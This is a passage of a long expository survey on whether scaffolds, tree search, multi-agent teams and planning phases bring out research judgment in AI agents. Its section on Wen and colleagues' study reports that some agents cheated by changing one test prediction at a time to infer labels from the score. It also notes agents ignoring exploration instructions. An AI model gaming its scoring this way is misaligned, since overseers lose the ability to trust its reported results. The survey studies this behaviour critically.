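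The same pooling makes it hard to trust the new version's positive findings. The researchers report that agents did better when their code moved further from the baseline and when their changes kept to a few main directions. Both correlations are small (0.12 and 0.14 in magnitude), and neither is significant within the tasks where gains are plentiful or within those where they are rare. The MLE-bench experiment by Audran-Reiss and colleagues remains better evidence that variety matters, because it directly reduced the variety of an agent's first drafts.

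### Fixing the steps instead of the search

A search algorithm can choose only among the attempts that the model and its tools produce. Toledo and colleagues, who introduced AIRA in 2025, separated the search policy from the operators. The search policy picks a node, and the operators are the prompts and procedures for drafting, debugging and improving code. They found that performance on MLE-bench depended on the combination of the two, so crediting or blaming the search policy alone could be a mistake. The models have changed since then, but newer experiments also show large gains from repairing the individual steps.

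Au and colleagues measured how much computation AIDE, running GPT-5-mini, lost to repeated debugging. In the original agent, 46% of nodes hit a bug that the same run had already met. Adding a shared list of errors and fixes cut this to 7.8%. Across 90 runs, gold medals rose from 22 to 38, and runs with no valid submission fell from 17 to zero. The agent's first repair attempt succeeded 72% of the time, up from 41%. The same kind of list raised gold medals from 18 to 29 for ML-Master, which chooses nodes with UCT.

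These changes are much larger than most of the differences between search algorithms. The scaffold had mainly been hiding the ability to write working code. But more working attempts give the agent more chances to pursue a good direction, as in the rainfall example.

The researchers also directly improved how the scaffold chooses branches, using Thompson sampling. For each branch, the scaffold keeps a probability distribution over how good the branch might be. The distribution starts flat, then moves up after good results and down after bad ones. To choose a branch, the scaffold draws a random number from each distribution and extends the branch with the highest draw. A branch with few results has a wide distribution, so the scaffold sometimes chooses it even if its average is mediocre. When the agent keeps hitting the same error, it goes back to the point where the error first appeared and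 chooses again.

This method reduced AIDE's failed runs from 33 to 15 out of 90 when the number of first drafts was fixed at 20, but it did little to raise the best scores. When tested in another agent, MLEvolve, it won five of nine competitions and tied one, but most of the differences were within the noise. Au and colleagues suspect that better selection helps so little because the model keeps writing nearly identical programs, so even a tree with many branches contains little variety.

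Apparent improvements in research decisions can also come from better reliability. The same researchers told AIDE to tune its hyperparameters and rewarded it for doing so, which raised its average score on one competition by 0.388. In the debugging experiment, only six of the unmodified AIDE's ten runs there had produced a valid submission, and those six averaged 0.969. If the four failed runs count as zero, bringing them up to that average would raise the overall score by 0.4 × 0.969, or 0.388. The same calculation reproduces the reported gains on two other competitions (0.218 and 0.097). So these gains probably came from fewer failed runs, and better tuning contributed little.

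### Letting a model choose the branch

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, replace the scoring rule with a model's judgment. They argue that a score reflects both the quality of a hypothesis and the quality of the code that tests it, so a carefully tuned ordinary idea beats a promising one that hasn't been tuned. Their system, Agentic Reasoning for Tree Search (ARTS), uses one model to choose hypotheses and another to write the code that tests them.

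OpenAI's o3 acts as the "scientist". It is given every node's score and hypothesis, and it can open any node to read the code and training log. It then picks a node to extend, not necessarily the one with the best score, and lists several hypotheses using a form of Verbalized Sampling. The scaffold draws one of them at random, because o3 tends to choose the first item on its own list. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, writes and runs the code. Its instructions are to implement the hypothesis as given, because without them it substituted its own ideas.

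One task, classifying patterns of brain activity, shows the intended benefit. Its score is an error, so lower is better. ARTS first converted the recordings into images and trained a standard image network on them, which gave an error of 0.557. The next two variations were worse, at 0.702 and 0.565. After similar setbacks, AIRA switched from image networks to hand-designed features, and attempts that built on those had errors of 4.08 and 9.43. In ARTS, o3 inferred from the logs of the two failed variations that the networks needed more training, because the error was still falling when training ended. ARTS continued with the same approach and eventually reached an error of 0.467.

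Kirgis and colleagues' agents handled this decision badly when they dropped promising hypotheses after weak tests. It suggests that a model can sometimes distinguish a bad idea from a good idea that was badly tested, if its scaffold lets it check.

Juneja and colleagues compared ARTS with AIRA, MLEvolve and a linear agent based on autoresearch on 22 tasks, with three eight-hour runs each. ARTS was best or joint best on 16 tasks, and its average normalised score was 15.3% higher than the next best agent's. They also labelled 111 steps by hand. Of the labelled steps, 45% in ARTS introduced a completely new hypothesis, compared with 3% in AIRA and none in MLEvolve. The rest were minor changes, such as adjusting hyperparameters.

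Part of ARTS's advantage in this comparison may come from a better-suited model rather than a better search. All the methods used Gemini 3 Flash to write code, but ARTS used o3 to choose hypotheses, while agents like its three rivals normally use one model to both choose and implement them. In tests on two hard tasks, o3 was the only scientist model that reliably beat the baseline. A fairer test of hidden ability would compare ARTS with a score-based search that also takes its hypotheses from o3.

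The scores may also be inflated. All four methods predicted which Titanic passengers survived with over 94% accuracy, while the best human result listed is 83%. The researchers report each run's best validation score, which favors lucky attempts and attempts that fit the validation data too closely.

Tests with parts of ARTS removed are more informative, because they leave the models unchanged. At the start of a run, ARTS makes the scientist study the data, the baseline code and the scoring script before it may propose anything. Removing this audit lowered the normalised score on the brain-activity task from 0.809 to 0.470, and removing Verbalized Sampling instead lowered it to 0.506. Neither part supplies knowledge about brain recordings, so o3 seems to have had relevant ability that would not have shown up with a plainer scaffold. Execution still mattered a great deal. When the researchers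 kept o3 and changed only the model that wrote the code, the normalised score on a language-modelling task ranged from 0.20 to 0.72.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the results of its own search during the search. One task was to navigate a maze that the agent could see only part of, so a network with memory was a natural choice. Other methods tried such networks but dropped them when early versions were unstable. The trained Qwen model returned to the idea and refined it. Its average reward was 53, compared with 30 without the training and 51 for o3. This is weak evidence that the model had hidden judgment, because the training used the task's scores to teach it which choices scored well.

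### How much of the choosing the score does

A search algorithm can raise an agent's score even if the model lacks good research judgment, because attempts can be selected by their scores, as they were in Karpathy's 700 experiments. Suppose the model has no idea which attempts are promising, and the quality of each one is a random draw from a bell curve. The final result will still improve with more attempts, because the best of 5 will be about 1.2 standard deviations above average, the best of 20 about 1.9 and the best of 100 about 2.5.

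All the agents in *FML-bench* had 100 steps of this kind, so we can't tell from the benchmark how much of their improvement came from the model's choices and how much from discarding failures. In tree search, the score also determines which branches the model works on during the run. A model might propose a good direction and a bad one with equal confidence, and the algorithm would still develop the good one if it happened to score higher early on. Someone who read only the final code would see a sensible line of research from the baseline to the result.

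The tasks also let the agent set only part of the research direction. For the coloured digits, the prompt names the dataset, the baseline method and the goal, which is accuracy on digits whose colours follow a different pattern. The agent can choose among families of methods, and may propose a new algorithm, but the prompt has already set the question and what counts as an answer. A better result on this task could show that the agent is good at picking methods, but it would be little evidence of whether the agent could have noticed that misleading colours were a problem worth studying.

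ARTS is harder to explain by the score alone, because o3 could extend nodes that a score-based search would have skipped. But o3 soon got a score for each choice, and a wrong choice took some time without affecting the best result.

The closest example of tree search on open-ended research is the original AI Scientist v2, which Lu and colleagues ran on research topics with no single score to improve. An automated reviewer rated papers from larger trees more highly, which suggests that search can help even without a fixed metric. But the reviewer is also a language model, and its accept-or-reject decisions on papers from after its training data ended had a balanced accuracy of 66%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

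The tree search begins after the agent has chosen its research idea. In the illustrated run, the idea was to suppress features that a network learns too quickly, so that it relies less on misleading shortcuts. Within the tree, the agent fixed a crash, balanced a dataset, added more datasets and tuned the strength of the suppression. These steps probably improved the study of that idea, but no branch pursued a different one.

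## Whether dividing the work among several agents helps

A tree search run by one agent mostly explores versions of a single research idea. A scaffold that runs several agents can start each on a different idea, or have an agent that writes no code propose the ideas.

Designers have tried three main arrangements. In a parallel team, each agent does its own research, from idea to experiment, and shares its findings with the others. In a divided pair, one agent suggests what to try and the other writes the code. In an idea pool, the scaffold collects many proposals and has a model rank them, sometimes through a tournament or a debate, before it uses much computation on any one.

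The agents are often copies of one model with different prompts and separate working memories. If a group of copies finds better directions than one copy alone, the model must have been able to propose those directions, though perhaps not to recognise them. A group also uses more computation, which can raise scores by itself, so a fair comparison has to give the group and the single copy the same total amount.

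### Nine agents and one score

Wen and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known parallel team, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters. The strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and it learned only from the teacher's labels. In the main task, the student learned to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

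The agents tried to raise a measure called performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that brings the student to 64.6% recovers 0.23 of that 20-point gap, and one that brings it to 79.4% recovers 0.97.

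Those two fractions are the study's main result. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of them recovered 0.23. The agents recovered 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison favours the agents somewhat. The humans were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned the test set into a validation set, to which the agents could fit their methods. Some agents also cheated, for example by changing one test prediction at a time and working out the correct label from the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, the team detected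 and disqualified such entries.

The team also tried two of the agents' methods on other kinds of data. The best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The 0.47 was still about double the human baseline. The other method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at checking code.

The researchers then tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, and it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 on the original task, so the method that recovered 0.97 may never have been tried in production. The tested method needs the untrained model to have clear preferences between two answers, and on production data those preferences were too weak. The researchers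 suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, since they tried only one simple way of doing it.

One failed trial doesn't show that the agents' other methods would fail too. But Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were developed on. That is predictable when ideas are picked by score from hundreds of hours of attempts.

### What the starting directions contributed

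Wen and colleagues ran the team with and without starting directions. In the directed version, each agent received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools (methods for examining a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. The directed team improved much faster and finished higher, but the undirected team still did almost three times as well as the human baseline, which puts its score a little under 0.7.

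The researchers attribute the difference to agents converging on the same kinds of ideas. They had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles. At each step, they calculated the Shannon entropy of how the agents were spread across families, leaving out late steps with fewer than five agents still running. Nine agents in nine different families would have an entropy of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. If six were working on self-training and three on ensembles, it would be about 0.9 bits. Entropy fell quickly in the undirected team as its agents crowded into a few families, but the starting directions prevented this.

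Crowding agents into a few families can make them miss excellent methods, even if every agent works well. Suppose that two of the eleven families each contain an excellent method and nobody knows which two. Nine agents spread over nine families would miss both 2% of the time, compared with 51% if they were crowded into three families.

The directions came from the research team, not from the agents doing the research. Wen and colleagues write that they provided the list, and Anthropic writes that "we prompted each one" with its own starting place. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 454*, a summary of a newsletter about the study, also says that a human assigned each agent its direction. Claude may still have helped with the wording, since none of these statements rules that out.

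The list could have helped by passing on the researchers' judgment or by getting the agents to work on different things. The second effect seems larger, because the directions were vague and the agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail. The agents also had to work out the specific methods themselves. One method, which recovered 0.75, kept the half of the training examples whose weak labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples. Someone told only to reweight the data would still have to work out most of that method.

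Still, writing nine starting points that are all worth pursuing takes some knowledge of the field. The researchers could test whether a model has that knowledge by having Claude write the vague directions too. The closest condition they describe used a pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance, and it led to much worse progress. Those ideas were also more specific than the human list, so the result doesn't show that Claude would have written a poor list of vague directions. The main comparison also used a single team of nine agents for each version, and the agents within a team influenced one another.

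### A follow-up in which human directions did not help

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested human directions more thoroughly. Each of their teams had five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train one kind of bad behaviour out of a small model, such as sycophancy, here meaning giving in to a user's mistaken belief. A method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the untrained model's benchmark results and perfect results.

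The researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours. The researchers then started each of 30 runs from one human idea and told the agents to implement it faithfully, build on it, and abandon it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups reached similar scores. Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas did not help either.

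This result appears to conflict with the earlier study, and several differences between the two may explain why. Opus 4.8 is a newer model and may need less direction. The humans contributed specific ideas this time, and Wen and colleagues had already found that specific ideas can do harm, while vague directions help. All the teams also began with a literature survey compiled by four other agents. If the survey laid out the main families of methods, it may have served the same purpose as the human list in the earlier study.

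The follow-up also weakens the case that convergence is harmful in itself. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In both cases the agents had settled on the approach that dominates the published literature, which is quite likely to be a good one for a well-studied problem. Idea diversity stayed flat or fell slightly while scores kept rising, and Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly the agents explored and how well they did. On two of the ten behaviours, the agents switched to another training method once it performed better.

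When the researchers made agents discard any method that a model judged insufficiently novel, scores matched or beat those of the ordinary runs. In separate conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour, though, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Pushing agents away from their usual ideas can lead them to a good method, but two trials are too few to show how often.

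The best agent method also beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which people had written ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues point out both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. It is better evidence of the value of fast, reliable scoring than of who had better judgment.

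### Sharing, extra hours and workflows

Nine agents that share what they learn should do better than nine that work alone, and the follow-up includes a small test of this. A team working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap with the shared forum and 17.1% without it. In a second comparison, the team closed 29.4% with the literature survey and 20.7% without it. Each condition was run only once, and Chen and colleagues call the results suggestive. The full system's result differed by about six points between the two comparisons, which is about as large as the apparent effect of the forum.

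Wen and colleagues also report that copying every finding into each agent's workspace worked better than having agents search a database, because an agent that browses can come across a useful result it wouldn't have known to search for. They don't give scores for this comparison.

Neither study's main results compare a team with a single agent working for the same total number of hours, so they don't isolate the value of using a team. A single agent with 800 hours, a record of its own attempts and an instruction to change families occasionally might have matched the nine. It would have taken a month, though, so there are still good practical reasons to use a team.

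The claim that fixed workflows harm agents also calls for caution. Anthropic describes the harm as severe, but the evidence comes from development logs. Wen and colleagues publish no scores comparing agents with and without a workflow, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The follow-up system, which two of the same researchers helped to build, has a fairly fixed routine. In every round, an agent reads the survey and the leaderboard, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods, and writes a short paper about its choice before it can train anything. Another model has to approve the code. Teams following this routine made progress on all ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues don't report how teams do without the routine, so these teams might have done better without it, but agents can evidently get good results on this kind of task while following a routine that makes them compare candidates.

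### An agent that only proposes ideas

In a parallel team, each agent still has to divide its attention between ideas and code. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the two jobs to separate agents. Their system, MLE-Ideator, has an implementer that writes and runs code for a machine-learning competition and can ask for help whenever its progress stalls. Each request contains one sentence about the problem, a list of what the implementer has tried and one sentence about what success would look like.

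The second agent, the ideator, gets this request together with the implementer's earlier code, logs and scores. It replies with a single next action, a reason, and a judgment on whether to keep refining the current solution or go back to an earlier one. The implementer rarely asks for help in its first dozen steps, but asks much more often once it has a working submission.

The researchers tested the system on 51 MLE-bench competitions, running it three times on each. A score of 0 matches the worst human entry on a competition's leaderboard, and 100 matches the best.

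| Implementer | Ideator | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | none | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B | 53.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen3-8B after training | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 25.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B after training | 29.8 |

In the most useful comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet advises a copy of itself. The score rose by almost eight points although no stronger model or human supplied ideas, so the single agent had left some of the model's ability unused. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, gained nothing from its own advice. Prompting a model for ideas can only bring out ability it already has, and an implementer that writes poor code may be unable to use a good suggestion.

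Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the content of the advice mattered, using 22 easier competitions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the implementer. They replaced the ideator with a fixed reply:

| Reply to a request for help | Average score |
|---|---|
| No ideator to ask | 69.7 |
| Always that it has no suggestions | 68.7 |
| Always "Keep improving the performance of your solution" | 75.0 |
| A real suggestion from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 |

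The empty reply made little difference, so pausing to describe the problem doesn't explain the gain. The vague reply contains no idea, yet it accounts for 5.3 of the 10.4 points that the real ideator added. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the implementer would otherwise have stopped too early. About half of the improvement came from telling it to continue, by their own figures, though they call this effect small and credit the improvement to high-quality guidance. The choice of direction can explain at most the other half. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and encouragement may do less for a newer one that already keeps working.

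Adding the ideator raised the average cost of a run from $0.90 to $1.40 and the average length from 15.0 to 17.4 steps. Every agent had the same limits of 50 steps and one hour, so the single agent could have continued but usually did not. The fixed replies control for the extra exchange but not for the real ideator's analysis of up to 32,000 tokens of history. None of these controls makes the implementer stop and write that analysis itself. The gain may therefore have come from deliberately reviewing progress, which a single agent could also do, rather than from having a second agent.

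Training the ideator changes where the directions come from. To train it, the researchers collected 1,000 moments from ten other competitions when an implementer had asked for help. Qwen3-8B suggested ideas for each moment, and an implementer tried each valid suggestion in a single step. A suggestion earned a reward of 1 if it improved the score, 0 if it didn't, and −1 if it was badly formatted.

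After this training, the small model was as good an adviser as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on average, and better when only the best of three runs counted (63.1 against 60.9). It suggested new input variables in 20.9% of cases, up from 13.4%, and changes to the training procedure less often. It had learned from the competition scores which kinds of suggestion tend to improve results, and this carried over to unfamiliar competitions. But the rewards also favoured ideas that help immediately, since an idea that needs three rounds of repair before it beats the current solution would have received no reward.

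### Ranking a pool of ideas

An agent that collects more ideas than it can test has to choose among them. In *AIM*, Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) built a system that keeps a growing pool of written ideas. In each round, a model groups the ideas into clusters, each a broad direction. It then uses the scores and lessons from earlier experiments to rank the clusters and the untested ideas within each one.

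The system works on several ideas at once. To choose each one, the model first decides whether to exploit a highly ranked cluster of ideas or explore a neglected one, then makes the same choice among the ideas in that cluster. Separate agents write and run the code. An auditor checks that the code tests the idea and, if it tests something else, rewrites the idea's description to match. Without that check, a good direction could get a bad record because of code that never tested it.

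When every system used Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIM averaged 67.0% on five tasks about making programs faster, compared with 65.4% for the best of the other systems. On five longer tasks, it averaged 55.8%, compared with 50.9%.

Choi and colleagues then removed one part at a time on a single task, which was to speed up attention, a calculation that language models use. They kept the same limit on experiments, so these figures come closer than most to separating the effect of better selection from that of more attempts.

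| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete AIM | 90.5% |
| No explicit choice between exploring and exploiting | 89.2% |
| Fixed schedule for how many ideas to test per round | 88.1% |
| No auditor | 87.6% |
| No clusters or rankings | 85.9% |

Clustering and ranking appear to matter most, but the evidence is limited. The competing systems' standard errors on this task ranged from 0.2 to 7.6 points, and several differences in the table are small by comparison. The reduced versions also still let a model choose. Without clusters and rankings, it picks from an unsorted list, so the 4.6-point drop measures the value of organising the ideas. Measuring the value of the model's judgment would require a version that picks ideas at random. The extra model calls for clustering and ranking also don't count towards the limit on experiments, though they use some of the time limit.

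AIM's records show why it needs to explore. One task was to select training data that would improve a model's ability to follow instructions. In the third round, AIM had 33 ideas in four clusters, and it tested two from the highest-ranked cluster. The idea it ranked first of six scored 0.119, while the one it ranked fifth scored 0.377, equal to the best result so far. A scaffold that tested only the top-ranked idea would have led to the wrong conclusion about the cluster.

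Choi and colleagues also work the coverage calculation in reverse, to find how many directions a search must try if it has no idea which are good. If G out of K directions are competitive, the search has at least a 1 − δ chance of finding one after trying

(K / G) × ln(1 / δ)

different directions. If one direction in twenty is competitive, a 90% chance takes about 46. Useful judgment would reduce that number, and the smaller the budget, the more such judgment is worth. When most directions are about equally good, on the other hand, careful refinement matters more than breadth. That may explain why an evolutionary system scored 82.7% on the data-selection task and AIM only 61.8%. Choi and colleagues suspect that the task mainly rewards fine adjustments to one recipe.

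In AIM, people set the task and the metric, and the model proposes the directions. The choice among directions draws on both the model's own judgment and the scores of related ideas, which the model sees when it ranks them.

### Tournaments and debates

*EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that ranks its ideas before running any experiments on them. A research agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the literature, then drafts, criticises and refines ideas until it has up to 21 candidates. It then compares them in pairs for novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity, and the results determine each idea's Elo rating. The highest-rated idea becomes the research proposal.

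In the standard Elo system, idea A's expected result against idea B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

and A's rating moves by a fixed step size multiplied by the difference between the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the expected one. With a step size of 32, an idea rated 1,100 that beats one rated 1,300 gains about 24 points. The favourite would have gained only about 8 by winning. The advantage for a scaffold is that the model never has to give an idea an absolute mark. It only has to say which of two ideas is better, and a few wrong answers are unlikely to ruin the ranking. But if the model consistently prefers the wrong kind of idea, more comparisons will only make the ranking more stable, not more accurate.

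Three expert judges usually preferred EvoScientist's ideas to those of the AI Scientist v2. On novelty, EvoScientist won 73% of the comparisons and lost 17%, and on feasibility it won 50% and lost 33%. But EvoScientist picks its best of 21 ideas in a tournament that uses the same four criteria as the judges, so it ought to do well. Expert ratings of ideas on paper have also poorly predicted how the projects turn out.

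Lyu and colleagues don't report a version without the tournament, or one that picks a candidate at random, so we can't tell how much the ranking adds. Their ablations remove the system's memory of which directions looked promising or failed in earlier projects. A model acting as judge found the ideas produced without that memory less novel in 80% of comparisons and less feasible in 83%. This suggests that the agent proposes better ideas when it can draw on its past results, which is different from choosing well among the ideas it has.

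A peer-reviewed conference track for AI-written research accepted all six papers that the EvoScientist team submitted, compared with 26 of 82 submissions overall. The model chose its direction without a score to guide it, so this case is more relevant to open-ended research than any of the competitions. But human researchers supplied the topics, and the team selected which six ideas to turn into papers.

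In Google's AI co-scientist, which works on biomedical problems, several agents propose hypotheses, criticise one another's and revise them. Lyu and colleagues summarise this approach as "generate, debate, and refine". A debate could improve on a simple comparison if one agent points out a flaw that the judge would have missed, such as a missing control group, but it could also favour whichever hypothesis is easiest to defend. Lyu and colleagues cite no test that separates the effect of debate from that of the additional model calls. Such a test could use the same number of calls to collect independent votes on the same hypotheses, then compare the debate's winner with the vote's winner in the laboratory.

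## Whether a required planning phase changes what agents do

A tournament or a debate can only rank ideas that agents have already written down. A scaffold can also require a single agent to spend a set period planning, in which it compares and tests directions before committing to one. If agents choose weak directions mainly because the scaffold lets them commit too quickly, a required planning phase should make the same model explore for longer and choose a better direction.

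Kirgis and colleagues added a required planning phase to their open-ended runs, and it barely changed what the agents did. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The team also published the graders' full reviews. Together, the logs and reviews show in some detail where the planning failed.

### Two unpublished papers

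The researchers call their method a shadow evaluation. An agent gets the central question of a paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade its answer as if reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question. Those authors also worded the questions, without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets. Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference.

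One paper, by a team that included researchers at the AI Security Institute, was about language models' personas, which are stable patterns of behaviour such as formality or caution. The agent had to find out whether a persona works like a position in a space of traits, which a developer can move by changing the model's weights. It had to produce a method of shifting chosen traits, evidence on whether the traits vary independently, and at least one test of whether a shift affects behaviour that the agent had not trained.

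The other paper, from the University of Toronto, was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as hospital records. TabPFN reads labelled examples alongside new, unlabelled rows and predicts the missing labels without further training. Its accuracy can fall unnoticed when the new rows differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. The design also had to depend on something specific to this kind of model, so that the same idea would fail or work less well with an ordinary one.

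Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw at extra-high reasoning. Each agent had $3,000 for model calls, rented GPUs, a virtual machine and the open web, and could check its remaining time and money. The original deadline was 120 hours. Both agents submitted drafts that listed what they would do with more time, and their own AI reviewer rated both drafts a weak reject, so the researchers gave them another 24 hours. The researchers also patched a software bug and asked for clearer writing, but did not steer either agent towards a research direction.

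The original authors rejected both papers:

| | Persona paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But their objections are specific enough that bias probably doesn't explain grades this low.

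### The 48-hour gate

The researchers first ran two pilots on the same questions with the model's reasoning switched off. Those agents explored too little and committed too early, so for the main runs the researchers told agents to explore for a minimum time and added a "gate". During the first 48 hours, an agent could start writing its paper only if a subagent judged that it had explored enough.

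The persona agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It quickly tested one, saw some positive results and ignored the other two. It stopped exploring after five hours.

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It kept exploring into the second day but never revised its approach after hour 14, even though it had more than 100 hours left. It committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than it had planned.

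Both agents acknowledged the exploration rules early in the run but later ignored them, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. Over several days an agent produces far more text than the model can read at once, so the scaffold repeatedly condenses the history, and the original instructions lose their influence.

The design of the gate probably contributed too. It restricted writing, but the agents' mistake was to stop considering alternatives. Under the gate, an agent could still settle on a method at hour five, spend the next 43 hours on larger experiments with that method, and start writing on schedule. The override was also weak, because a subagent running the same model may well agree with the agent that five hours is enough. The paper doesn't report whether either agent used the override.

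The instruction to plan did not produce much planning, so the runs give little evidence about what Opus 4.8 would have found if it had actually compared three methods for 42 hours. A rule about experiments might have been harder to get around than a rule about hours. For example, the scaffold could prevent the agent from dropping a method before testing it on two real datasets.

Hours may also be a poor unit for an agent to plan in. The researchers suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in a given time, because they learned from people, who can't revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the draft again.

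### Good hypotheses, weak tests

The graders found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable, so the agents apparently didn't need a longer planning phase to propose adequate directions. The agents went wrong when they tested the hypotheses.

The agents relied on small, hand-made or artificial datasets, and many of their experiments had too little data to detect an effect reliably. The order of testing made this worse, because the agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, rejected it after a weak test and moved on to a safer one, so they tended to end up with the least interesting idea on the list. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, observed in a progress report that the hypotheses became narrower and duller as the agent discarded each one.

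A longer list of hypotheses does little to make up for weak tests. Suppose two of an agent's six hypotheses are correct, and a quick test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. If the agent tests each hypothesis once, it misses both correct ones 49% of the time (0.7²). If it runs three independent tests of each, it misses both only 12% of the time (0.7⁶). More planning time would therefore help most if the agent used it for repeated or stronger tests.

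The reviews suggest that the two agents made different mistakes, though. The persona agent set out to show that the traits it trained would carry over to untrained behaviours. An early test found no such effect, and the agent dropped the claim. Africa largely blames the small, home-made training sets for the agent's failure to produce the harmful behaviours it planned to study, which are hard to produce anyway. The agent may therefore have abandoned a good direction because its test was flawed.

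The TabPFN agent tried to build its alarm from signals inside the model, such as which examples the model attends to. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, wrote that in his experience these signals don't work. The agent was probably right to reject them, so a rule against rejecting hypotheses early would not have helped much. Its error was to conclude from a handful of failures that no internal signal could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap", and then to write a paper about that conclusion instead of looking for another kind of signal.

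The agent instead proposed an alarm that doesn't use the model's internals. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes to the data but only 0.60 on real ones (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Nguyen also pointed out that the alarm closely resembled methods others had already published.

### Failing to start over

A researcher without a new idea can still recognise that the current one has failed and go back to exploring. The agents constantly corrected themselves on a smaller scale. When a replication on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The persona agent compared its method with a rival given the same training budget, and accepted the result even though it overturned the paper's main claim.

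Neither agent restarted its project, although each could have given the question to a fresh subagent. The persona agent came closest to changing direction. During the extra day, it committed nine hours on three GPUs to a new method. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the negative result and stopped. It had almost two-thirds of its budget for model calls left at the end, and the TabPFN agent had 59% left.

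Criticism from AI reviewers should have given the agents a reason to start over. Each agent could send its draft to three outside AI reviewing services and to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and filled in a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of review, the subagents never recommended acceptance.

The subagents also noticed many of the problems that the human graders later raised. Africa complained that the persona agent had hand-picked the five traits it studied. The agent's final review had already described those traits as "the friendliest possible case". The TabPFN agent's final review pointed out that six failed statistics don't prove that nothing can work, which was Nguyen's main objection. The agents mostly responded to such criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Nguyen praised how thoroughly the TabPFN paper stated its limitations but still gave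 it the lowest possible grade.

Kirgis and colleagues think the agents failed to set priorities. A fatal objection appeared in the same list as a dozen minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The subagents were also too lenient, usually giving a weak reject to work that the experts rejected outright. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside service, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Only one of the two agents used the paid credit it had for the strongest service.

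A scaffold could take this decision away from the agent. For example, after three rejections it could start a fresh copy of the model with the original question and a short list of what had failed. The researchers didn't test a forced restart. It might help if the model can find a better direction on a second attempt, but the reviewers would also have to recognise that direction. Models are often close to chance when they compare written research proposals.

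### More reasoning, a rewritten scaffold and another agent

If the scaffold was hiding better judgment, other attempts at elicitation might have brought it out. The researchers tried three.

The main runs used much more reasoning than the pilots. The agents read the literature more carefully, wrote better and worked closer to the deadline, whereas the pilot agents had finished within a few days. The pilot papers were too poor to send to the original authors, so there are no grades to compare. The instructions also changed between the pilots and the main runs, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to reasoning alone. Neither the extra reasoning nor the exploration rules stopped the agents from committing early. The researchers wanted to try the maximum reasoning setting, but agents often timed out on it.

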